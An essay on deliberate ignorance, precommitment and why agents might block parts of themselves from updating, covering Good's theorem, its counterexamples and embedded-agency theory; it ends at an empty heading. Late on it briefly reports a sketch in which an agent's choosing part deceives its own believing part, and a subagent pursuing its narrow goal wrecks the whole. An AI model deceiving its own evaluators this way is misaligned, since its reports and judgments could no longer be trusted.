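# Deliberate ignorance, precommitment and hostile hardware: why an agent might stop parts of itself from updating

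## What it means to stop part of an agent from updating

An agent practises deliberate ignorance when it chooses not to learn something it could easily learn, or keeps such information from part of itself. It precommits when it removes one of its later options, or makes it harder to choose, so that its later decision cannot depart from the plan. Both limit how new information can change the agent's behaviour. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and theorists of artificial agents have written about them, largely because the textbook theory of rational choice gives a lone agent no reason to do either.

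In an everyday case, a lecturer marking essays keeps the names on the papers covered until she has recorded the marks. She could easily read them, but she suspects that her memory of how a student looked and spoke in class would affect the mark for the writing without her noticing.

Her suspicion has some support. *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (2014) reports an experiment in which 159 academics and teaching assistants marked the same short email by a student, "Cathy", for the quality of its writing. Some had just watched a video in which Cathy, well-groomed, gave a good talk on another subject, some had watched her give a poor one in casual clothes, and the rest had seen no talk. The email scored 3.4 points out of 100 higher after the good talk than after the poor one, with the no-talk group in between. The effect was small and rather fragile. The trend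 across the groups accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in marks, and the direct comparison between the two videos was not statistically significant unless the researchers moved three outlying scores closer to the rest. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) pooled 20 experiments with 1,935 graders and also found that irrelevant information about a student shifted marks, by about a third of a standard deviation. *Exploring Anonymous Marking to Mitigate Marking Bias* (Chan, 2025) reports that withholding names helped, but it adds little because the teacher was studying their own marking.

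### Agents, parts and updating

The lecturer is the agent here. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses among acts to achieve some goal, so a firm or a computer program can be one too. A part of an agent, or sub-process, is anything inside it that takes in information and affects what the agent does, such as a module, a later self, a member of a team or a component of a program. This definition is deliberately loose, so the lecturer on Monday, who covers the names, and the lecturer on Tuesday, who marks, count as two parts of one agent.

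Decision theorists have mostly modeled agents without considering their parts. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) opens by criticizing traditional models for placing the agent outside its environment, with no need to reason about its own internals. The survey covers agents that are physical systems like any other, whose parts can be modified and can work at cross purposes.

Updating, or conditionalisation, means replacing an agent's probability for a claim with its probability given the new evidence. A probability here is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, which philosophers call a credence, and the probability the agent starts from is the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as two steps. The agent first sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities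 until they sum to 1.

Suppose the lecturer has 100 students and takes 20 of them to be strong writers. From experience she thinks that 60 per cent of strong writers give a good talk, and 30 per cent of everyone else. She now learns that Cathy gave a good talk. Of the strong writers, 12 would have done so, and of the other 80 students, 24. The evidence excludes the 64 students who would have spoken badly, and among the 36 who remain, 12 are strong writers. Her probability that Cathy is one rises from 0.2 to 12/36, or one in three. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a line, with H for "Cathy is a strong writer" and E for the good talk:

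P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.33

After a poor talk the figure would have been 8/64, or 0.125.

An ideal Bayesian agent has one coherent prior, always conditionalises correctly without using time or effort, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a lecturer who nominates a student for a writing prize gains 3 units of utility if the student writes well and loses 1 unit if not. If the probability that the student writes well is 0.2, nominating has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so she doesn't nominate. If the probability is one in three, the expected utility is about 0.33, so she does.

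Such an agent can still show something like a halo effect. Suppose the lecturer then reads Cathy's essay, and a strong writer is twenty times as likely as another student to produce prose like it. If the talk and the prose are independent given how well the student writes, the lecturer's probability that Cathy is a strong writer should be 0.91 after a good talk, 0.74 after a poor one and 0.83 if she heard no talk. The lecturer is right to count the talk when judging who writes well. But if the mark should depend on the text alone, the talk should not affect it, and some of the gap described as bias in the experiments might be sensible inference used for the wrong purpose.

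The ideal agent knows about the talk but can easily work out what it would have concluded without it, and it bases the mark on 0.83. More generally, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues point out in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that in standard models, an individual who judges some data useless can carry on as though the data had never arrived. The problem arises when processing is automatic. The human lecturer cannot remove the talk's influence from her impression of Cathy's prose, because she has no separate access to the two, so she covers the name.

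Nobody meets the Bayesian ideal, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, demands credences exact to potentially infinitely many digits, a perfect fit among them, and certainty about every truth of logic. Bayesians reasonably reply that one can strive for a standard one cannot reach, but this does not tell an agent what to do about a part that it knows falls short. The part may have too little time or memory, or it may err at random. Its errors may also favour ends that the agent rejects, in which case the agent runs on what some writers call hostile hardware.

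### Five measures

An agent in that position has several things it can do, and writers on the subject slide between them.

1. The agent never obtains the fact. A man whose father carries the mutation for Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal illness of the brain, turns down a free genetic test.
2. The agent obtains the fact but keeps it from one part. A city receives bids for a road contract and strips off the bidders' names before its assessors score the proposals.
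3. The agent lets the part know the fact but fixes what the part may do. The same city announces the weight of every scoring criterion before the bids come in, and an assessor who recognises a bidder must still apply those weights.
4. The agent deletes the fact afterwards. An employer destroys its record of an old complaint against a worker before the promotion panel meets.
5. The agent shields its goals from change and leaves its beliefs open. A founder writes a charity's purpose into a charter that the trustees cannot amend, whatever they come to learn about the world.

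Declining the test and removing the names from the bids are both deliberate ignorance, while announcing the weights is precommitment. The lecturer who covers the names is doing the same kind of thing as the city with its nameless bids, because the university still has every name on file and only the marking is done without them.

For some purposes it makes no difference whether a part lacks a fact or has it but doesn't use it. Trimmer and colleagues give a statistical example. An analyst wants to know how far education raises wages, and both education and wages influence people's hobbies. If she holds hobbies fixed, she creates a false link between education and wages, because among people with the same hobby, a low level of education makes another explanation for the hobby, such as a high wage, more likely. More data will not remove this false link, so she should leave hobbies out. Her estimate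 will then be the same whether she never collected data on hobbies or collected it and didn't use it.

Not knowing a fact and ignoring it are no longer equivalent when other people are watching. Trimmer and colleagues discuss the blind trust, in which a politician hands investments to a manager and does not learn what they are. A politician who knew her holdings but ignored them might vote the same way, but voters can see that a trust keeps the information from her, while they cannot see her ignoring it. Liverpool John Moores University's staff guidance page *Anonymous marking* similarly justifies hiding names as a way to reduce bias "or the perception of bias".

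Precommitment can pay where ignorance would be no help at all. The essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* has a blackmailer who predicts people almost perfectly. He holds an embarrassing secret and demands $100 for his silence. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only to people who he predicts will pay. Someone who has already put it out of her own power to pay never hears from him. She may know everything about the case, including that $100 would be a cheap price once the threat was on the table. What protects her is that her act no longer depends on what she knows, and that he can foresee this. (Against a blackmailer who could not foresee it, she would have tied her hands for nothing.)

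The same separation appears in a discussion under another essay, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, which is about updateless agents. These agents follow the policy that is best according to their prior, even after observations that make another act look better. (A policy is a rule for which act to take after each possible observation.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, objects there that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything, unless someone intends to punish it for knowing. The essay's author agrees, but replies that the hard choice is whether to let a future action depend on a fact, not whether to learn it, and that the agent has to make this choice before learning the fact.

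Deleting a fact resembles never having known it, but the agent may have acted on the fact before the deletion, and others may remember that it knew. Some agents can also delete information much more easily than others. It is easier for an employer to shred a file than for a person to stop recognising a name.

The charter differs from the other examples because it protects goals without affecting information. In the standard model, evidence changes an agent's probabilities but never its utilities, so the ideal Bayesian agent has this protection by assumption. A physical agent stores its goals in ordinary parts, and whatever changes those parts can change the goals. The charity's trustees might come to favor new purposes without making any mistake about the facts.

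### What deliberate ignorance is not

*Homo Ignorans*, an article that did much to popularise the term "deliberate ignorance" in psychology, defines it as the conscious choice "not to seek or use knowledge". This is wider than the definition above because it includes people who have the knowledge and choose not to act on it. The wider definition suits a survey of human behaviour, but it is awkward here because it groups the nameless bids with the announced weights, and only the nameless bids leave the assessor uninformed.

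Declining information that isn't worth the effort or risk of getting it is ordinary prudence, and Trimmer and colleagues set this case aside as uninteresting. Whether a refusal belongs to this case can change with circumstances. Learning which snakes bite once meant risking a bite, so it made sense to avoid them all. When the snakes are behind glass, people can learn the same thing with almost no risk, but many still won't go near them. Trimmer and colleagues count this as a fairly extreme form of deliberate ignorance, though one may doubt how deliberate a reflex is.

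Forgetting can have the same effect without a deliberate choice like the employer's use of the shredder. A spectator who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on that one, a rule psychologists call the recognition heuristic. This works surprisingly well, but only for a spectator who knows some names and not others. In a computer model by Schooler and Hertwig, which Trimmer and colleagues describe, the heuristic worked best at a middling rate of forgetting, because with too little the model recognised both names and with too much it recognised neither.

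It is most important to distinguish deliberate ignorance from self-deception, because deliberate ignorance need not involve a false belief. The man who turned down the Huntington test has one parent with the mutation and one without, so his chance of having inherited it is 50 per cent. If he is a Bayesian, he believes that figure both before and after he declines the test, and he can still use it to decide to buy insurance or put off having children. Some economists instead model people who choose their beliefs for comfort, and such a person, while untested, may settle on any figure from 0 to 100 per cent. Trimmer and colleagues apply this to HIV. Someone who convinces himself that his risk is zero feels no anxiety but goes without treatment if he has the virus. Self-deception and deliberate ignorance can also reinforce each other, because staying untested lets him keep the comfortable belief,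 and wanting to keep it gives him a reason to avoid the test.

Some ignorance can be explained without a faulty part. A reader of a murder mystery does not turn to the last page, because knowing the culprit would spoil the book. A theory that lets beliefs count directly towards utility explains most of that choice, since the knowledge itself is unwelcome. The lecturer's choice is harder to explain. She doesn't mind knowing whose essay it is, and will want to know as soon as she has finished, but she objects to what one part of her would do with the name.

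The objection is also her own, which is not true of everyone who is kept from knowing something. An assessor in the city's purchasing office might gain by secretly finding out which bidder is which. The assessor's ignorance serves the city, but it may be a plain loss by the assessor's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* notes that value in decision theory means value according to the agent. One therefore has to say whose values and probabilities are being used before calling any of these measures a gain. If the agent as a whole is the judge, the question is when an agent does better, by its own standards, if a part of it knows less or may not act on what it knows.

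## Why an ideal Bayesian agent never gains by refusing free information

An ideal Bayesian agent has no use for deliberate ignorance. The best-known proof is in a short note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent has to choose an act and can first look at some free evidence. Good proved that the expected utility of looking and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing at once, and higher if there is any chance that the evidence will change the choice. The difference is the value of information, so free information never has negative value for such an agent.

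Good did not claim to be the first. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists several earlier versions, including two manuscript pages from the 1920s by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1954 proof by the statistician L. J. Savage. Savage also argued informally that "the person is free to ignore the observation", a line quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. The agent can still do anything it could have done without the evidence, so having the evidence cannot leave it worse off.

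### The proof

Let s stand for a possible state of the world, a for an act, U(a, s) for the utility of doing a when the state is s, and e for one way the evidence could come out. Σ means a sum over all the cases.

1. Without the evidence, the agent works out the expected utility of each act and takes the highest:

   V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

2. P(s) is the average of P(s | e) over the possible results, weighted by how probable each result is. The expected utility of any single act is therefore also an average, over the results, of what it would be after each one. If EU(a | e) is the expected utility of a once the agent has updated on e, then

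   V(now) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e)

3. With the evidence, the agent waits for the result and takes the act that is best given that result. It does not know in advance which result will come, so it values the opportunity to look at the average:

   V(look) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e)

4. Let a* be the best act without the evidence. After any result e, the agent can still do a*, so the best act given e is worth at least EU(a* | e). This holds for every result, so it also holds for the weighted average, and V(look) ≥ V(now).

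Skyrms points out that the two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. The formula for the agent without evidence takes the maximum of the averages, while the formula for the agent with evidence takes the average of the maxima. The second value is never lower than the first, and the two are equal only if a* is still a best act after every result that could occur.

Suppose a hypothesis H has probability 0.7. Act A yields +10 if H is true and −10 if H is false, and act B always yields 0. The agent can run a free test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether H is true or false. Without the test, A has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the agent picks A. The table shows what happens on average in 100 such cases if the agent runs the test.

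| Test result | Cases with H true | Cases with H false | Total payoff from A | Total payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56 | 6 | +500 | 0 |
| Negative | 14 | 24 | −100 | 0 |

After a positive result, the probability of H is 56/62, or about 0.90, and the agent still picks A. After a negative result, the probability is 14/38, or about 0.37. A then has an expected utility of about −2.6, so the agent switches to B. Its total utility over the 100 cases is 500, or 5 per case, compared with 4 without the test. The gain comes entirely from the 38 negative results, where the agent avoids a total loss of 100.

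Looking does not help in every case. In 14 of the 100 cases, H is true and a negative result leads the agent to give up a payoff of 10. The theorem concerns only the payoff the agent should expect before seeing the result. A weaker test can be worthless, though not harmful. If the test were right only 60 per cent of the time, A would be the better act after either result, and the agent would get 4 on average with or without the test. A perfect test would raise that average to 7.

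Ramsey showed the same result with a graph of the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of H. In the example, the line is flat at 0 until the probability reaches 0.5, where A becomes the better act, and then climbs to 10, so it bends upwards. A test moves the agent's probability from 0.7 to either 0.90 or 0.37, but the average of these, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 0.7. On a line that bends upwards, the weighted average of the heights at two points is at least the height at their weighted average, so the agent expects to do at least as well with the test as without it. The agent expects to do better only if the possible new probabilities lie on both sides of the point where it would change its act.

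### What the proof assumes

Skyrms and Wheeler both set out premises on which the result depends, and neither suspects a mistake in the mathematics. Put together, and with a few that other writers have added, the premises are these:

1. The agent has one precise prior, and the prior is countably additive. This means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them holds, even if the list of possibilities is infinite.
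2. The agent ranks acts by their expected utility.
3. The evidence costs nothing to collect or to use, and it is private, so that nobody else reacts to the agent's having it.
4. The state of the world does not depend on the act or on the choice to look, and each act is worth as much after looking as before.
5. The agent is certain that it will update correctly.
6. Whoever chooses after the evidence arrives has the utilities that the agent has now, and acts on them.

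For each of the first four, writers have found cases in which ignorance seems better. In some of these cases, the agent expects beforehand to do worse by looking, so it ought to refuse. In others, it would lose little or nothing by refusing, but that doesn't give it a reason to refuse.

### Information that costs something

In the passage that Wheeler quotes, Good himself recommends taking further evidence into account provided that the cost of collecting and using it is negligible. In the example above, the test is worth 1. If working out what the result means costs the agent 1.5, it should refuse the test, even though the result itself is free. This is the ordinary prudence that the previous section set aside, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent is only subtracting a cost from the value of the information. But it matters for limited hardware, where thinking always takes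 time and energy.

Free information can also do harm if it delays the choice. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always put off its decision to get more free evidence. If the agent follows Good's theorem at every step, it gathers evidence forever and never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with looking at the evidence once and then choosing, so it does not support a policy that may never lead to a choice. An agent has to assess such a policy as a whole, including the chance that it never decides.

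Skyrms applies this to a puzzle in which the free information comes from the agent's own deliberation. A demon who predicts people well has put money in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent will not take, $1,000 if that is box A or $1,100 if it is box B. Leaning towards B gives the agent evidence that the money is in A, but if it then leans towards A, it has evidence that the money is in B. If the agent tries to decide by tossing a coin, the demon will boil it in oil. An agent that keeps taking account of its own leanings may never choose a box, in which case it may do better to pick one at once and stop deliberating.

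Sometimes knowing something makes an option worse, as it did for the reader of the murder mystery in the previous section. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* uses a similar case to show a gap in the proof. A woman would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but she would prefer the biography if she first read a summary of the novel's plot. Suppose the butler did it. That fact alone doesn't make the novel any less gripping, because she doesn't know it. Reading the summary spoils the novel because she learns both who did it and that she now knows.

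The proof leaves out the second of these facts. It assumes that exactly one of the possible results holds whether or not the agent looks, but "she knows that it was the butler" can hold only if she looks. The essay concludes that in realistic cases the things an agent might learn never meet this condition. That seems right, but for most evidence it doesn't undermine the theorem, because the payoffs do not depend on whether the agent has looked. A commenter on the essay replies that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act from reading it with suspense. This reply preserves the theorem by accepting that looking changes what the acts are worth. On either account, she should refuse the summary.

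Skyrms gives a more literal example in which looking changes the value of an act. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. At the crucial moment he says he is sure it is dry, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Costello clearly should not have looked, but his test was not free, because it used up the match.

An agent can also lose by learning something when others know that it has learned it. Wheeler reproduces a game in which a player's payoff drops from 2 to at most 1.5 if she learns the state of the world and her opponent knows that she has, so she should refuse the information.

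### When the choice to look is itself evidence

Stranger cases arise when somebody has predicted what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A good predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted it would take both.

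Decision theorists disagree about what to do. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcomes the agent should expect given that it performs the act. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that the million is there, so an evidential agent takes only that box. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. The choice can't change whether the million is already in the box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so a causal agent takes both.

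Now suppose the predictor offers a free look inside the opaque box before the choice, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Skyrms argues that an evidential agent will decline. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent that declines and takes only the opaque box expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. An agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because it then knows what the opaque box contains and taking both adds $1,000. But agents that take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so the expected payoff from looking is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

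The proof fails for this agent at the third step, where V(look) weights each result by the agent's present probability for it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* considers an agent convinced that it will decline the look and take one box. This agent is nearly certain that the box is full, so the formula gives looking a value of almost $1,001,000. The agent should have used the probability that the box is full given that it looks, which is low.

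A causal agent loses nothing by looking here, since it will take both boxes either way. Skyrms argues that the theorem holds for causal decision theory in general, provided only that the results leave the value of each outcome unchanged and inform the agent about the state of the world without altering what an act would do in a given state. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with two more predictors.

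In the example called "Rain", a causal agent chooses between a black box and a white box and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. The weather has no bearing on the boxes, but a predictor filled them according to whether she expected the agent to look. If she expected it to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. Before deciding whether to look, the agent thinks either prediction equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which it currently values at 0.5 × $2 = $1. If it looks, it will become confident that she predicted this and take the black box, which it currently values at only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. It therefore prefers not to look.

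The other example is "Middle Knowledge". A psychologist knows which box the agent would take if nothing favoured either, and she has put $1 in that box. Somebody who saw her do it slips the agent a note that names the box, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is true. The agent will get $1 if it leaves the note unread, but if it reads the note it will follow it and can expect only $0.90. It cannot secure the $1 by reading the note and then ignoring it, because its choice would no longer be the uninfluenced one that the psychologist predicted.

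These examples do show that Skyrms's conditions are too weak. He assumes that looking does not affect the state of the world, but in "Rain" it is enough that looking is evidence about the state. The essay's author proposes two conditions that would close most of the gap. Each result must be as probable on the supposition that the agent looks as on the supposition that it chooses without looking, and an act must be as likely to pay off after the agent has found out a fact as when the fact holds but the agent hasn't found it out. Even these do not cover "Middle Knowledge", which breaks a further assumption about how a causal agent values a choice that it has yet to make. (The essay's summary of Good's proof states the central inequality the wrong way round, but none of the counterexamples depend on this slip.)

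Under the decision theory in question, the agent should refuse the information in all three predictor cases. In "Rain", though, if the agent could bind itself to take the white box, it could watch the weather without any loss, because it estimates beforehand that the box is worth $1 whether it looks or not. Looking is harmful because the agent will choose again afterwards.

### Priors that are not a single probability distribution

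Many textbooks and teachers hold that information can hurt in games and in problems with predictors, but not when one person chooses alone. Wheeler calls this the received view and thinks it is wrong, because it assumes that the person has exact probabilities. He would pay no more than €10 for a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup, and if he owned the ticket he would not sell it for less than €90. These prices give him a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.9 for a German win, and he has no single estimate between them. A set of probability distributions can represent such a person's beliefs.

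When this person updates every distribution in the set, the range can widen. Sometimes it widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, which statisticians call dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision from conditioning and note that it conflicts with the theorem that free information is worth acquiring.

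In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and who then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how common each disease is. She also knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but not in which parts or by how much. Suppose a third of such patients have tuberculosis, the doctor must treat for one disease or the other, and a wrong treatment counts as a loss of 1. If she ignores the address and treats for flu, her expected loss is 1/3.

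If she tries to use the patient's address, her probability of tuberculosis changes from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1, because for all she knows, everyone from that neighbourhood who comes to her has tuberculosis, or nobody does. If she wants the smallest loss in the worst case, she should then toss a coin, which raises her expected loss to 1/2. The same would have happened with any other address.

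This happens because the worst case changes with the evidence. If the doctor learns that the patient lives in the north, she guards against the possibility that all her northern patients have tuberculosis, and if she learns that the patient lives in the south, she guards against the same possibility there. The two possibilities cannot both be true, since only a third of her patients have the disease. Her worst-case judgments after each result need not average out to her judgment before, as they must for an agent with a single prior.

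Grünwald and Halpern prove that a doctor in this position cannot improve on ignoring the address if she judges a rule by its worst expected loss. She cannot exclude the possibility that address and disease are unrelated, and if they are, no rule that uses the address does better on average than the best fixed treatment. That treatment has the same expected loss however the two are related, so no other rule has a lower worst case. Another advantage of the fixed treatment is that the loss she expects from it is the loss she will get on average.

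This result permits the doctor not to read the address, but she can also read it and treat for flu anyway. She has a reason to avoid reading it only if she expects to reapply the worst-case rule after reading it, because she would then abandon the plan she now thinks best. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency, and it cannot arise for an agent that has one prior and conditionalises. The result also depends on her knowing nothing about how address and disease are related. If she knows something about the relation, ignoring the address may or may not be the best rule, and if she knows the exact relation, she should use the address.

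Some agents adopt a single prior for convenience, without believing it. Grünwald and Halpern consider a statistician who uses a standard "noninformative" prior because it is easy to compute. The statistician has to predict an outcome that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and loses 1 for wrongly predicting 0 and 1.4 for wrongly predicting 1. A clue is available, but it is unrelated to the outcome. After four observations, there is a probability of about 0.35 that chance patterns will mislead the statistician into predicting 1, which makes the expected loss about 14 per cent higher than if the statistician had ignored the clue.

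Ignoring the clue works better here only if the clue is useless or nearly so. If the clue had matched the outcome perfectly, the same statistician would have predicted correctly after four observations, while someone who ignored it would have been wrong half the time. The problem arises because the standard priors give zero probability to the clue being irrelevant. Grünwald and Halpern suggest a prior that raises this probability to one half, and they accept that Good's theorem holds for anyone who judges by a prior that expresses their real beliefs.

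A different problem affects priors that spread belief evenly over infinitely many possibilities. Statisticians sometimes use a flat prior over the whole numbers, which they call improper because its weights add up to infinity. Giving each number probability zero and the whole set probability one turns it into something like a probability, but then countable additivity fails.

Suppose an agent has such a prior for each of two positive whole numbers, X and Y, and treats them as independent. It can take a bet that pays 2 if X is larger than Y and costs 1 if not. By symmetry, the chance that X is larger is one half, so the bet is worth 0.5. Somebody then offers to reveal X for free. If X is 1,000,000, only 999,999 numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so the agent becomes certain that Y is larger and turns the bet down. The same happens for any other value of X. The agent can foresee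 this, so it should refuse the offer and would even pay up to 0.5 to avoid learning X.

In this case the second step of the proof fails. The probability that X is larger is one half beforehand and zero after every possible result, so it does not equal the average of its possible later values. The agent expects looking to harm it, so it should refuse. Still, no physical process picks a whole number in this way. The example is mainly a warning against using an improper prior as a rough approximation and then taking all its consequences literally.

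### Too little memory

An agent with a proper prior may lack the memory to keep track of it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) studies an agent that tries to find out which of N possible states the world is in but has only M memory states. In each period it makes a guess based on its current memory state, receives a noisy signal, and then stays in that memory state or moves to another. Before the first period, it chooses the rules for guessing and moving that do as well as possible in the long run. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would eventually identify the true state.

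Suppose the world has three equally likely states and an agent has three memory states. The signal points to the true state half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. In one simple design, the agent records the latest signal in memory and guesses the state it points to, so it is right half the time.

In another design the agent never guesses the third state of the world. Its three memory states form a line, with confidence in the first state of the world at one end, confidence in the second at the other, and doubt in the middle. The agent rarely leaves either end, and it ignores signals that point to the third state. It can be right nearly 80 per cent of the time when the world is in the first or second state, but it is always wrong when the world is in the third. On average it is right about 53 per cent of the time, more often than the agent that tries to learn about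 all three states. By Leung's formulas, the two designs do equally well when the correct signal is three times as likely as each wrong one, and trying to learn about all three states works better when signals are clearer than that.

Leung proves that for any number of states above two, and any memory size, there are problems in which the best design ignores at least one state. It may ignore states that are improbable, unimportant or hard to tell apart from others. But for any fixed problem, the best design ignores nothing once the memory is large enough. The shortfall from perfect learning shrinks at least exponentially as the ratio of M to N grows.

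The agent gives up a conclusion here but still receives every signal. In the example, it would lose nothing if the signals for the third state never arrived, so limited memory reduces what the agent loses by staying ignorant. It does not make receiving signals harmful, because the agent can receive one and leave its memory unchanged. The agent would have a reason to block a signal only if it could not stop the signal from disturbing its memory, and then it would no longer be updating as it had planned.

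### Relying on the later chooser

None of this explains why the lecturer in the previous section covers the names on her students' essays. The names are free information, nobody has placed bets on whether she will read them, and she can remember a name. She may even have a precise prior. But she doubts that she will update correctly. The city had a different reason for removing the bidders' names, which was that an assessor might not share its utilities.

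Skyrms shows that the theorem depends heavily on this kind of trust and little on the details of learning. The agent might half-hear a remark that makes a claim more probable without settling it, or simply think harder, without learning any definite fact it could put into words. The proof still works if the agent regards whatever it will come to believe as something it will have learned. This means that, on the supposition that its later probability for a claim will be 0.9, or any other figure, it gives the claim that same probability now.

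Savage's argument also depends on this trust. A person is free to ignore an observation only if the part that receives it can set it aside, and is willing to when the person's present goals require it. An ideal Bayesian agent meets both conditions by definition. The argument's premises fail for an agent whose parts are unreliable, because it cannot be certain of updating correctly, or whose parts have different aims, because it cannot be certain that the later chooser will share its utilities.

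## Hostile hardware and rules that overrule one's own judgment

The lecturer who covers the names on her students' essays distrusts part of her own mind. Like any actual agent, she is a physical object inside the world she reasons about, so she lacks several things that an ideal Bayesian agent is assumed to have.

### What an agent loses by being part of the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

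Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, let alone a model of every way it might be. This undermines Bayesian updating, which works by ruling out possibilities on a list. If the list omits the truth, an agent can update correctly and still go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its probabilities may then swing back and forth forever.

For example, suppose an agent considers only two possibilities about a coin, that it lands heads three times in four or that it lands heads one time in four. It gives each a probability of one half, so it expects heads half the time. This is correct, because the coin is fair. The agent then watches some free tosses. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first possibility, and each tail divides them by three. Once heads are ahead by four, the odds are 81 to 1, and the agent puts the chance of another head at 0.74. It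 will now pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, losing 20 cents on average. It would have turned the ticket down before seeing any tosses. If it keeps watching, tails will eventually lead by four, and the agent will be just as sure of the opposite.

This example is consistent with Good's theorem, because the agent's prior led it to expect that the tosses would help. But the example also shows that such an expectation can be unreliable, since the agent would have done better without the tosses and could not have worked that out from its own beliefs.

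Emmy also doesn't know everything that follows from her beliefs. An ideal Bayesian who learns the rules of chess immediately knows whether White can force a win, but Emmy might know the true laws of physics and be able to work out only roughly what they imply. She can't easily fix this by treating each new proof as evidence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable set of probabilities fits all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, and that an agent who simply updates on what it proves ends up with wildly oscillating beliefs.

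An agent can't always know all the consequences of its choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the certain 0.5, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew everything its program implied would know which option it was going to pick, and would then prefer the other one. So no agent that chooses deterministically can know all the consequences here and still pick the option it prefers.

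Finally, Emmy has parts, and they may work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant sketch a deliberately crude design in which one part forms beliefs and another chooses acts, using those beliefs to judge how well things are going. If the choosing part becomes much more capable than the believing part, it may find it easier to deceive the believing part than to improve the world. Dividing up work can also cause conflicts. An agent that builds houses might give the stairs to a part whose only goal is to build good stairs, and that part might build a splendid staircase that ruins the house.

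Recent work has given embedded agents a more exact theory, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei, it stands outside whatever it is learning about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct remedy, which is to let the agent predict its own actions together with its observations, as if one process produced both. They prove that the resulting predictor can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. However, the proof needs an adversary to pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself. A technical correction to the probabilities removes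 the failure for environments without randomness.

Another remedy uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with agents that form hypotheses about whole universes containing themselves, and that are uncertain about their own future behaviour as well as everyone else's. When several such agents meet, each one's hypotheses include the truth about all of them. Their predictions of one another therefore converge on the truth, without an endless regress of agents modelling each other's models.

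This repairs much of what Emmy lost, but Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that no computer could run their agents, that all the agents must consult the same oracle, and that any practical approximation will probably leave the truth off the agent's list of hypotheses again. Even the ideal version can get stuck. If an agent believes that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, it never does so and never finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own algorithm or goals.

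These agents still update perfectly and pursue a single reward, which matters more for deliberate ignorance. The theory lets an agent include itself in its model of the world, but no part of that agent miscalculates or has different goals.

### Limited, faulty and hostile hardware

People often run limited, faulty and hostile hardware together as "bounded rationality", but they call for different remedies.

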